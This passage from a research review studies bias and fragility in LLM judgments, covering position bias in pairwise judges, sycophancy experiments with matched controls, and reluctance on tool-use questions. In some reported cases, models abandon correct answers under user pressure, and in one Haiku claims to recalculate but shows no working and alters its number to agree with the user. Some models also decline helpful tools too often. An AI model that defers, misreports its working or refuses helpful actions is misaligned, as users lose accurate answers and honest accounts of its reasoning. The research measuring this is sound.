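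Developers often have a model compare two answers and choose the better one. Showing the same two answers in the opposite order creates another mirrored pair. If the model was choosing by position rather than by the answers themselves, it will pick a different answer after the swap.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for separating a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Let θ be the judge's preference for answer A and β its preference for the first slot. The log-odds of choosing A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Adding the two and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. One order alone cannot distinguish a judge that prefers A from one that prefers whichever answer comes first.

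They tested three judges at temperature zero on summaries of news articles from the SummEval collection, with ties allowed. The table covers the pairs of summaries for which a judge's verdict depended on their order. The last column gives the probability, calculated from the fitted β, that the judge picks the first of two equally good summaries if it does not call a tie.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | Second slot both times | First slot both times | Other | Fitted β | Picks first of two equals |
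|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 | −2.35 | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 | −0.57 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 | −0.11 | 45% |

Haiku's 794 to 1 split is a very clear sign of systematic bias, because fragility would split such cases evenly, whatever the quality of the summaries. Under the formula, the odds of choosing the first slot twice rather than the second slot twice are e^(4β) for any pair of summaries, because θ enters the two orders with opposite signs and cancels. Closer pairs produce more order-dependent verdicts, but the ratio of first-slot to second-slot verdicts among them stays the same. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio of 27 to 273 gives a β of −0.58, almost exactly the fitted value. Haiku's β is certainly large but hard to estimate precisely, because its ratio depends on a single exception.

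DeepSeek's pattern looks more like fragility. A constant push toward the second slot cannot make a judge choose the first slot twice, so those 38 cases require disturbances that vary from one prompt to the next. There may also be a slight push. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38 only about 0.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as effectively unaffected by position because the plausible range for its β includes zero. Many of the pairs share an article or a summarising system, so the 0.5% figure overstates the evidence for a push, and it is unclear from these data whether DeepSeek has a small bias.

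### Position bias and the quality gap

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured in 2023 that the order of multiple-choice options matters when a model is uncertain between its top choices, and that position bias then helps decide between them. Their conjecture combines boundary fragility with systematic bias, and Huang's fits support it for yes/no questions. For judges that compare two answers, the conjecture implies that order should matter most when the answers are about equally good.

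Early evidence came only from close pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested position bias on pairs of similar answers, produced by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. Most judges favoured the answer shown first. The test had no set of clearly unequal answers for comparison, so it showed that judges had a position bias on close pairs but not that closeness mattered.

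Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, came closer to testing the conjecture. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles, and the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length because judges had favoured longer ones. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts changed when the order was reversed, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

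The pairs whose verdicts changed were barely more similar than the rest. On a measure of similarity in meaning that runs up to 1, they averaged 0.876, against 0.868 for pairs with consistent verdicts. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because two summaries can be similar in content and differ in quality, or the reverse. Nearly all the pairs were also close paraphrases, which left little variation to test. Zarei and colleagues think that judges fall back on position when they can find little difference in quality. That is plausible, but their data do not establish it.

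Their results are clearer on which slot the judges favoured. When the summaries came before the article, all four judges chose the second slot in both orders more often than they chose the first slot in both orders, although one was close to balanced. When the article came first, three of the four reversed. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from favouring the second slot by 3.6 to 1 to favouring the first by 52 to 1. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured slot was the one next to the article. Random disturbances would not produce a ratio of 52 to 1, so this is a systematic bias, but it depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

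GPT-4o-mini was the exception, favouring the second slot in both layouts. It did the same in *BayesJudge*, where the article also came first. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won a majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A split this uneven would occur by chance 2.4% of the time. Correcting for the position bias measured in one setting may therefore increase the bias in another.

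The judges had real preferences despite their position bias. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which a judge chose the same summary from every pair in both orders. At most 1.7% of these sets showed circular preferences, where the judge preferred the first summary to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. For some judges, though, fewer than a fifth of all sets had consistent choices in both orders.

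Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had judges compare an answer with itself, so that there was no gap between the two. Verdicts ranged from +2, a strong preference for slot A, to −2, a strong preference for slot B, with zero for a tie. On 500 ordinary pairs shown in both orders, Nemotron, a mid-sized Nvidia model, had an average pull toward slot A of +0.89. When the two answers were identical, it called a tie only 42.3% of the time, and its average verdict was +0.92. The pull was about as strong for identical answers as for ordinary pairs, as expected if the bias shifts the score by a constant amount.

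The other two judges, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, had an average pull of −0.33 toward slot B on ordinary pairs, but they called identical answers a tie 95.8% and 99.6% of the time. If position mattered more the closer the answers were, its effect should have been strongest on identical answers. These judges may recognise repeated text, which would make identical answers a special case rather than just a very close pair. Alternatively, "tie" may cover a range of scores around zero, so that a small push leaves identical answers inside the range and affects only pairs near its edges.

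Gondara and colleagues also compared each judge's preferences, after removing the position effect, with the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers. The correlations were 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and 0.10 for Nemotron, which also had the strongest position bias. Three judges are too few to establish a rule, but a judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones would have only weak preferences between most pairs, so even a moderate position bias could decide most of its verdicts.

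A direct test would group pairs of answers by the size of their quality gap and measure the position effect within each group. The test must measure the gap without using the verdicts being tested. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first in both orders has picked each answer once, so its verdicts make the two look equally good, even if one is much better and the bias overrode the difference. Grouping pairs by those verdicts would guarantee that position bias appeared only on close pairs. Human ratings would avoid this problem, as would separate numerical scores from the same judge, which Huang used to measure closeness in the moral dilemmas.

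## Cues that argue for one answer

Researchers have to examine the flips caused by typing errors to learn whether they favour one side, but with some other perturbations the direction is clear in advance. If a user tells the model "I'm fairly confident Anna shouldn't have to pay", any push should be toward Anna. A model's tendency to go along with its user is called sycophancy. It is a systematic bias if the user's remark gives no good reason to change the verdict, but some remarks do give one.

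### Why pushback needs a control

In a typical pushback experiment, researchers ask a question, object to the model's answer, ask again and count how many answers change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?" But the experiment had no run without the objection, and some answers change just because the model has to answer twice.

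In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered. In the control, they replaced both the advice and Gemma's own first answer with "xx". Their averages imply that Gemma still changed about 12% of its answers. When they left its first answer visible and hid only the advice, it never changed its answer. A control that hides the first answer would therefore be the wrong comparison for an experiment that shows that answer.

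*Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that the measured rate also depends on whether the objection names an alternative answer and on where the prompt puts its formatting instructions. A matched control has to keep all such details the same and remove only the objection.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) introduces SycoLens, a method built around such a control. Each test replays a question, an answer the model has already given, one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control deletes the user's line and keeps every other character. Huang and Zhang measure the line's effect as the share of answers that change when it is present minus the share that change in the control. Of the 14 earlier studies they compare, seven had a partial control, such as neutral text in place of the user's objection, and seven had none.

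### The SycoLens replays

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They added GPT-6 Astra too late for the main comparisons, which cover the other ten. Most of the questions came from a set of 240 short first-person accounts, and the models had to say whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers did not treat either verdict as correct. A second set of questions, about the result of a simple arithmetic program, had correct answers.

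The user's line took one of nine forms. Three were opinions that asserted the opposite verdict with increasing confidence, and one agreed with the model's answer. Three challenged the answer without stating a verdict, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a flat statement that it was not right. The last two were insults.

In one account, the narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 preliminary runs and in the control. When the user said they were fairly confident it was wrong, the model changed its verdict to "wrong".

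### Close items and settled ones

Huang and Zhang used the preliminary runs to measure how close each item was to a model's decision boundary:

u = 1 − |2p̂ − 1|

Here p̂ is the share of the 21 runs that gave one of the two answers. If 17 runs give the answer that Anna should pay, p̂ is 0.81, 2p̂ − 1 is 0.62 and u is 0.38. u is twice the share of the less common answer, so it is 0 when all the runs give the same answer and close to 1 when they split almost evenly. Items counted as near the boundary if u was at least 0.35, which takes four or more runs with the less common answer.

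A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 percentage points larger on items near the decision boundary than on items where all 21 runs agreed. For the mild challenge "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was 36.5 points. Yet the unanimous items accounted for between 53% and 61% of the opinion's total effect in Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6-Luna, the three models most affected by opinions.

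Both results can hold because there were far more unanimous items than items near the boundary. Sonnet 5 had only ten items near the boundary, so the opinion's effect of 91.7 points on them amounts to about nine extra flips. The effect on unanimous items was only 17.5 points, but Huang and Zhang's averages imply about 212 such items, which makes about 37 extra flips. The items in between added about 15 more, for a total of about 61.

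Small random disturbances cannot easily explain the 37, since the control removes ordinary variation between runs. A strong push could, because unanimous verdicts can have very different margins. Models that give an answer 95% and 99.99% of the time will both often produce 21 matching runs, but a push might reverse only the first model's verdict. The opinion might instead have had an unusually large effect on particular stories. Researchers would need the log-odds before and after the user's line to tell these two explanations apart.

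An item's closeness to the decision boundary matters less as the pressure on the model grows. *Jagged Judges* had nine models judge whether an AI's replies were harmful, using one sample of deliberately difficult items and one ordinary sample. Repeated expressions of mild doubt flipped 28.0% of verdicts on the difficult items and 19.6% on the ordinary ones. When other models argued against the verdict for up to ten turns and adapted their arguments to the judge's replies, at least one of three persuaders changed the verdict in about 70% of cases in each sample.

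In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of switching to an incorrect answer by checking whether the model's original answers were consistent. They ran each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times, then offered the model a new, incorrect option. If all the runs had agreed and the model still switched, they called it "pure sycophancy". If the runs had disagreed, they called the switch "uncertainty-driven". On economics questions, seven models switched an average of 10.1% of the time when the runs had agreed and 37.6% when they had disagreed. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%.

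These results show that uncertainty matters, but they do not separate fragility from bias, because a push of constant size would also flip more of the uncertain answers. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual measures overestimate sycophancy because they include uncertain items. But if the push works only because of the model's tendency to agree, the flips on those items are sycophantic too. The study also has no control condition that omits the new option, so its higher rate on uncertain questions includes some answers that would have changed anyway.

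### Objecting to an unusual answer

Regression to the mean can also occur within a conversation. Suppose a model usually chooses Ben, but a researcher starts from a rare run in which it chose Anna. If the model switches to Ben after the user objects, the switch looks like deference, even though a fresh run would probably have chosen Ben anyway.

Huang and Zhang tested this by replaying answers that a model had given in only a minority of its runs. Across nine models, a fresh run on these items would have produced the other answer 79% of the time. When the minority answer was in the conversation without the user's line, the model switched to the other answer only about a third of the time, so having given an answer made the model more likely to repeat it.

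A fairly confident opposing opinion then raised the switching rate by between 33 and 77 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The models abandoned their minority answers almost regardless of the objection's content. Any objection seems to have made the model less committed to its earlier answer, and the model went back to its usual one. Huang and Zhang conclude that flip rates measured on minority answers mostly reflect this return rather than deference to the user.

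The supporting line tests whether the content of the user's remark matters or whether any remark would unsettle a minority answer. It has the same wording as the fairly confident opinion but agrees with the answer in the conversation. It made the models less likely to abandon that answer in eight of ten cases, so the content did matter. The models still tended strongly toward their usual answers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna abandoned about 39% of their minority answers even when the user agreed with them.

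The two lines can also give a rough estimate of each effect. Suppose a model abandons a verdict for Anna 35% of the time without a remark, 85% when the user disagrees and 25% when the user agrees. Disagreement changes the rate by +50 percentage points and agreement by −10. Half the difference between these changes, 30 points, is the push toward the user's view. Half their sum, 20 points, is the unsettling effect of any remark. Saturation makes this inexact for probabilities, as it does with a mirrored pair.

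GPT-6 Astra rarely changed its answers. It flipped from its usual answers twice in 24,000 replays. It flipped from its minority answers in 16 of 1,100 replays after challenges and insults, and 12 of those flips came after "Are you sure?". In another 1,100 replays, which covered the control, the opinions and the supporting line, it flipped from its minority answers only once. The little instability this model showed therefore had no visible connection to the user's stated opinion.

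### Opinions and challenges affect different models

The models that gave way most to an opposing opinion were not the ones that gave way most to a challenge, which suggests that sycophancy is not one general weakness. The table shows four of the clearest cases from the moral questions, in percentage points above the control.

| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion | "I don't think your answer is right" |
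|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The ten models' rankings were similar across the three opinions, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and across the three challenges, with an average of 0.88. The average correlation between an opinion's ranking and a challenge's ranking was −0.01. Huang and Zhang also found this separation when they used 80 new accounts and reworded every line.

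Boundary fragility alone is unlikely to produce this contrast. A model with many items near its decision boundary should be easy to move with either kind of remark, and both kinds did have much larger effects near the boundary. The contrast suggests that models differ in how strongly each kind of remark pushes them, and not just in how many of their verdicts are easy to change.

Even within one kind of remark, the size of the effect follows no simple rule. As the user's stated opinion went from hesitant to certain, its effect on Sonnet 5 rose from 18.5 to 31.2 points, while its effect on Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.6 to 10.8. The effect of a challenge also depends on its exact wording. For Sonnet 5, an earlier wording of the mild challenge and the final wording differed in effect by about 20 points.

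*Jagged Judges* found a similar separation among items. Items that flipped after a counterargument often also flipped after an appeal to expert authority (rank correlation 0.69), but the correlation between flips after mild doubt and flips after a false claim that three reviewers disagreed was only 0.36. If closeness to the decision boundary were all that mattered, the same items should flip under every kind of pressure.

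The answer format complicates this. In the main SycoLens test, the models replied freely and ended with a verdict. When they had to answer yes or no instead, the rank correlation between opinions and challenges rose from about zero to 0.65. This was partly because pressure changed how often the models said "no". Huang and Zhang asked both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Under pressure, the balance of answers moved toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and line and toward "yes" in only nine. For only the questions where a flip required a "yes", the correlation was 0.34.

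So an objection can push a model toward the user's view and also toward the word "no". A benchmark whose only question is whether the action was acceptable would not separate these two effects. A pull toward "no" would look like agreement with the user if the model's first answer was "acceptable", and like resistance if it was "wrong".

### Two options and five

*Jagged Judges* found that, on the same items, verdicts leaned toward stricter answers such as "unsafe" with two options and toward more permissive ones with ratings from 1 to 5. On the 1-to-5 scale, a flip was a move of at least two points, such as from 4 to 2.

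A general bias toward strictness cannot explain both results. The paper suggests that a rating can drift toward the permissive end through intermediate scores, whereas a two-option verdict has to change all at once. The timing fits part of this account. Under mild doubt, 14.0% of two-option verdicts had flipped after one challenge, compared with 0.5% of ratings. After ten challenges, the figures were 26.7% and 12.3%. But ratings can drift toward strictness just as gradually, so the account does not explain why they mostly became more permissive.

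The mix of starting verdicts is another possible explanation. Strong pressure flips even verdicts far from the boundary, so the more common starting verdict will tend to produce more flips. If the judges called more items safe when they had two options and more items unsafe on the graded scale, the lean could reverse without any difference in how easily pressure changed their verdicts. Ruling this out would require comparing "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts with equal margins on each scale.

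A similar problem affects the finding that pressure usually makes judges less accurate. Under scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of flips moved away from the correct label, which the paper interprets as sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment. But if a judge is right on 60% of items and gives way equally often whether it is right or wrong, 60% of its flips will be from right to wrong. The result could also come from judges that yield regardless of whether they are right, with no particular tendency to abandon correct verdicts.

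### When giving way is reasonable

If the user says "I watched Anna lock the bicycle", the model has new evidence and should probably reconsider its answer. Even a bare opinion can be evidence when the user is likely to know. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), 14 models answered 42,000 factual questions with no user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one. A single flip rate would count answer changes in either direction as sycophancy.

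An opinion's influence only partly matched its value as evidence. Opinions that the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. But incorrect opinions lowered accuracy the most when the user wrote "we think" instead of "I think", which adds no evidence. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, compared with 16 when the user attributed the same incorrect answer to an expert. Some of this drop may reflect a reasonable reading of the prompt, because the "we" version also asked "What do we think the answer is?", which could be a request for the user's own view.

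Two models arrived at similar flips in very different ways on the SycoLens arithmetic questions. Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to an objection by checking its work. It wrote out intermediate values in 15% of its replies in the control and in 70% to 91% under four of the six opposing opinions and challenges. Of those replies with intermediate values, 85% to 94% ended with the correct answer. The fairly confident opinion had an effect 51 percentage points larger on the model's wrong answers than on its correct ones.

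Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, with an effect about 17 points larger on its correct answers. In one example, the program's counter ended at 87, and the model had to say whether it was above or below 93.5. Haiku first calculated 93 and correctly answered "smaller". After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no new working and changed its value to 94, which supported the user, and its answer to "larger".

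Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how much Gemma should have changed its mind. They told it how often the model advising it was right, so the advice had a definite value as evidence. With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser that is right half the time provides no information, and the prompt said that 50% was random chance. The table compares this standard with what Gemma did when it could not see its first answer.

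| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is justified if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (so never) | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice from an adviser with 60% accuracy justifies a shift of about 0.4 in log-odds, but Gemma behaved as though the justified shift were about 2.4. Gemma changed its answer less often as its confidence rose, as expected under both fragility and bias. The size and direction of the shift point to bias. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice changed it by only 1.10 times as much. If Gemma had simply given the adviser too much weight, both figures should have been high.

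A second bias worked in the opposite direction, and two biases that partly cancel can make a model look more reasonable than it is. When Gemma could see its first answer, opposing advice changed that answer 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer made Gemma more confident, although it gave Gemma no new information.

In most moral disputes, no adviser's accuracy is known, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an opinion affects models differently when it comes from the user rather than someone else. Models gave probabilities for moral judgments, judgments of cultural acceptability and forecasts of how conversations would end. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third party's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. A model that treats the opinion only as evidence should give similar probabilities whoever holds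 it.

For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.08, enough to move a probability from 50% to 52%. Most of the shift was therefore not specific to the user. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, moved slightly away from the third party's view, but changing the source to the user added 0.62, enough to move a probability from 50% to 65%. This looks much more like sycophancy. The comparison is less conclusive when the user could know more than a stranger, as people often do about their own quarrels.

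Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities followed from its own estimates. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to Anna having forgotten to lock the bicycle. The prompt then adds that nobody heard a lock being cut, which the model rates as 80% likely if she forgot and 40% likely if she didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she forgot should now be 67%. If the model gives 75%, it has overreacted, and a user who blames Anna will push it further from 67%, but if it gives 55%, the same user may push it closer.

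This happened with GPT-4o mini. When it moved toward the user's opinion, its typical error grew by about 10 percentage points if it had previously overreacted to the evidence and shrank by about 10 if it had underreacted. A shift toward the user's opinion can therefore improve a model's answers without being a reasonable response to anything. But the 67% target leaves out the user's opinion, so any weight the model gives that opinion counts as a mistake under this measure, even if the user was there when the bicycle disappeared.

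## Judgments along a graded scale of evidence

Researchers usually use the tested model's own answers or ratings to estimate how close an item is to the decision boundary. In a stronger design, they build the items themselves, so they know how much evidence each one contains.

Researchers could write seven versions of Anna's dispute that differ only in how well she secured the bicycle, from leaving it unlocked on the pavement to chaining it to a railing with two good locks. They would run each version many times, with and without the sentence about the colour, and plot how often the model decides for Anna. A bias toward borrowers would shift the curve, so that Anna could win with a weaker lock, while random disturbance would only flatten it.

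Such curves sometimes level off before they reach 0% or 100%. Zhang gives a formula that perception researchers often fit:

p(t) = γ + (1 − γ − κ)F(t; α, β)

Here t is the strength of the evidence, F is an S-shaped curve, α is its threshold and β determines how gradual it is. The lapse rates, γ and κ, set the floor and the ceiling. If a model answers one story in ten at random, its curve runs from 5% to 95%, and fitting a formula without lapse rates would make the slope seem gentler than it is.

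### Signal detection theory

Many tests have only two levels of evidence, with some cases where the right answer is "yes" and others where it is "no". Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, separates two reasons for errors in such tests. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes". Both come from the hit rate, H, which is the share of "yes" cases that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, FA, which is the share of "no" cases that get one:

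d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.16) = −1, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) = +1. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the underlying model to a memory test. Each case produces an amount of evidence drawn from a bell curve centred on +d′/2 for "yes" cases and −d′/2 for "no" cases. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds c.

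Suppose a written agreement settles 200 disputes, and the borrower owes money in exactly half of them. Two models decide whether she should pay:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" when she owes money | 50 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| "Pay" when she owes nothing | 16 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion, c | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The models are equally accurate and equally good at telling the disputes apart, but A favours borrowers and B favours lenders. Moving both criteria to zero would remove both biases but raise accuracy only to 69%.

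Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair like this on When2Call, a benchmark that tests how well a model decides when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have (c = +0.76), while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it should not have (c = −0.64).

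### How well the two quantities match fragility and bias

The criterion corresponds to systematic bias, because adding a fixed amount to every score has the same effect as lowering the criterion by that amount. However, a high criterion may be appropriate if a wrong "yes" does more harm than a wrong "no". The best evidence of bias is a criterion that moves when something irrelevant changes.

Sensitivity (d′) corresponds less closely to fragility. Random disturbances lower it, but missing information does too. A model without information about what a humidifier does can't distinguish the cases where one would help, yet it may give the same wrong answer on every run and under every rewording. A model with high sensitivity can still be fragile on cases near its criterion.

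Sensitivity can also be low because a model has the relevant information but does not use it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. After that training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so it generally leaned more toward "AI" for human articles than for AI ones. Noise can only bring d′ toward zero, and bias shifts the criterion, so neither can produce a negative value. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states distinguished the same articles well, with a median d′ of 2.66.

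### An evidence score computed by rule

Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about everyday tools, to place every model on the same scale of evidence. In a typical question, a room is very dry, the goal is to return it to normal humidity, and the model must judge whether using a humidifier is a wise choice.

Each situation has a state, v, which is zero when everything is normal. The words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" stand for distances of 1, 2 and 3 from zero. Each tool has a direction, δ, of +1 or −1 and a strength, μ, from 1 to 3. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the situation to normal:

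ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

A very dry room has a state of −2. A humidifier of strength 2 brings the room to zero, so ΔU is +2 and the right answer is "yes". An industrial dehumidifier of strength 3 would instead take the room from −2 to −5, so ΔU is −3. In a dangerously wet room, with a state of +3, ΔU is −2 for the humidifier and +3 for the dehumidifier. All four questions require the same knowledge of the two tools, but the right answer depends on the state of the room.

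Language models labeled the direction and strength of each tool, which may have introduced errors. When a model from another family repeated the labeling for 150 tools, it assigned the same strength to 67% of them and differed by one step on the rest. Dong and colleagues simulated errors at this rate and found that they made models appear slightly more likely to say "yes", so they cannot explain a bias against "yes".

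They tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and fitted this curve to each:

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

This is the earlier score formula, with the known evidence as the score. The slope, a, measures sensitivity, and the crossing point, τ, is the criterion. A model with a positive τ outputs "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

Two models can have almost the same slope (a) but very different crossing points (τ). Qwen3-32B had a = 0.58 and τ = +0.14, which gives a 75% chance of "yes" at ΔU = +2 and 22% at −2. Qwen3.5-27B had a = 0.57 and τ = +2.68, which gives 40% and 6% at the same two values.

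Of the 39 models that answered without reasoning first, 21 had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those were too reluctant to say "yes". For 16 of the 21, the confidence interval lay entirely above zero. Another six models had crossing points beyond the ends of the scale, four on the reluctant side and two on the willing side.

Sensitivity rose with model size within a family, from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Sensitivity on FLIPACT predicted sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.7, but criteria on FLIPACT were almost uncorrelated with those on three of the four. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, used tools too readily on When2Call but was too reluctant on FLIPACT (τ = +1.85). A criterion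 therefore describes a model on a particular task, not its general caution.

### A step instead of a smooth curve

The models' answers depended on whether a tool would help or harm, but hardly on how much it would do so. The table shows the median rate of "yes" answers among the 21 models.

| Evidence, ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

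The rate jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. All the questions at zero involve a tool that works in the right direction but overshoots, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. The models accepted these tools about as often as tools that helped. They accepted other unhelpful actions less often, with a median "yes" rate of 8% when the situation was already normal.

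This is a problem for the smooth-curve model, which assumes that more evidence makes "yes" more likely. If only the sign matters, a question at +3 is no further from the decision boundary than one at +1, and the fitted slope mostly measures the height of the step. In nine of the 21 language models, the "yes" rate never reached 50%, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign and rank of τ, not its exact value.

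The fitted τ also depends on sensitivity, since it closely follows c divided by d′. The median "yes" rates were 47% for helpful tools and 15% for harmful ones, which correspond to a d′ of about 0.96, a c of about 0.56 and a τ of about 1.8. Halving d′ without changing c would roughly double τ. Using c instead of τ also gives a count of 18 reluctant models, so the general finding holds with either measure.

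A "yes" rate near 50% might suggest that the models were guessing afresh on each helpful question, as they would if every question lay on the boundary. But when Dong and colleagues reran nine models with a new random seed, each repeated 93% to 100% of its answers. Guessing would have produced agreement on only about half the helpful questions. The models must have been consistently accepting some helpful tools and rejecting others, which is closer to the pattern noise of human judges than to random disturbance. (The sampling settings excluded unlikely answers, which would have made the runs agree more.)

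Reasoning before answering significantly raised sensitivity only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In several larger models, it lowered the criterion, τ, instead. For Qwen3.5-27B, τ fell from +2.67 to +1.57. This model rejected a rivet gun for a very loose joint without reasoning but accepted it with reasoning. It correctly rejected the rivet gun for a jammed joint both with and without reasoning.

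### Reluctance to act or a liking for "no"

A model may have a high criterion because it requires strong evidence or because it is biased towards the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated these explanations by pairing questions with reversed versions such as "Is using the humidifier a mistake?", where a "no" favours using it. Huang used the same kind of pairing with moral dilemmas.

The crossing point is τ_d + b in the ordinary wording and τ_d − b in the reversed one, where τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the bias toward the word "no". Qwen3-14B crossed at +2.62 in the ordinary wording and at about +1.46 in the reversed ones, which gives a threshold of +2.04 and a bias of +0.58. Its high crossing point in the ordinary wording therefore came mostly from its evidence threshold. Qwen3.5-27B had a threshold of −0.17 and a bias of +3.24, so its apparent caution came almost entirely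 from the bias toward "no".

Of the 16 models tested this way, a bias toward answering "no" explained the reluctance of four (three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B). The other 12 still had a positive threshold. That count somewhat overstates the result, because only seven were reluctant under all three reversed wordings. The other five gave mixed results or answers that the curve did not fit.

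Jev, the commercial decision model from the audit of social bias, provides another check because it returns the probability that a statement is true and so can't be biased toward an answer word. It was also reluctant on FLIPACT (τ = +1.35) and had the same step in its answers. But its criterion depended on the available options. On When2Call, c was −1.15 when Jev judged a single statement and +0.02 when it could choose among using a tool, asking a question and declining.

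### Moving the criterion deliberately

If the criterion and sensitivity are separate, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this with steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activations while it answers. They found the direction by comparing the activations when the model answered "yes" with those when it answered "no", without using the correct answers.

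On When2Call, steering increased Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool use from 37% to 55% and lowered c from +0.39 to −0.13. The other four models in the main experiment shifted in the same direction, mostly by less. However, the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why sensitivity stayed similar.

The next experiment was a better test. They trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies, a method called distillation, and then turned the steering off. They used half of FLIPACT for training and tested the models on the other half:

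| Model | Criterion τ, before | Criterion τ, after | Sensitivity a, before | Sensitivity a, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

No change in sensitivity was statistically significant. A further test ruled out changes larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b but was inconclusive for the other two models. Steering in a random direction and then distilling moved τ at most a fifth as far.

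Most of the shift was a preference for "yes". Distillation raised Qwen3-8B's rate of approving tools by 30 percentage points in the ordinary wording but lowered it by 11 points in the reversed wordings. Distillation may also have had a broader effect, because on two benchmarks without a "yes" answer, the distilled models used tools more readily than models trained only to favour "yes". Those differences were small, with c falling by 0.04 to 0.07 on When2Call.

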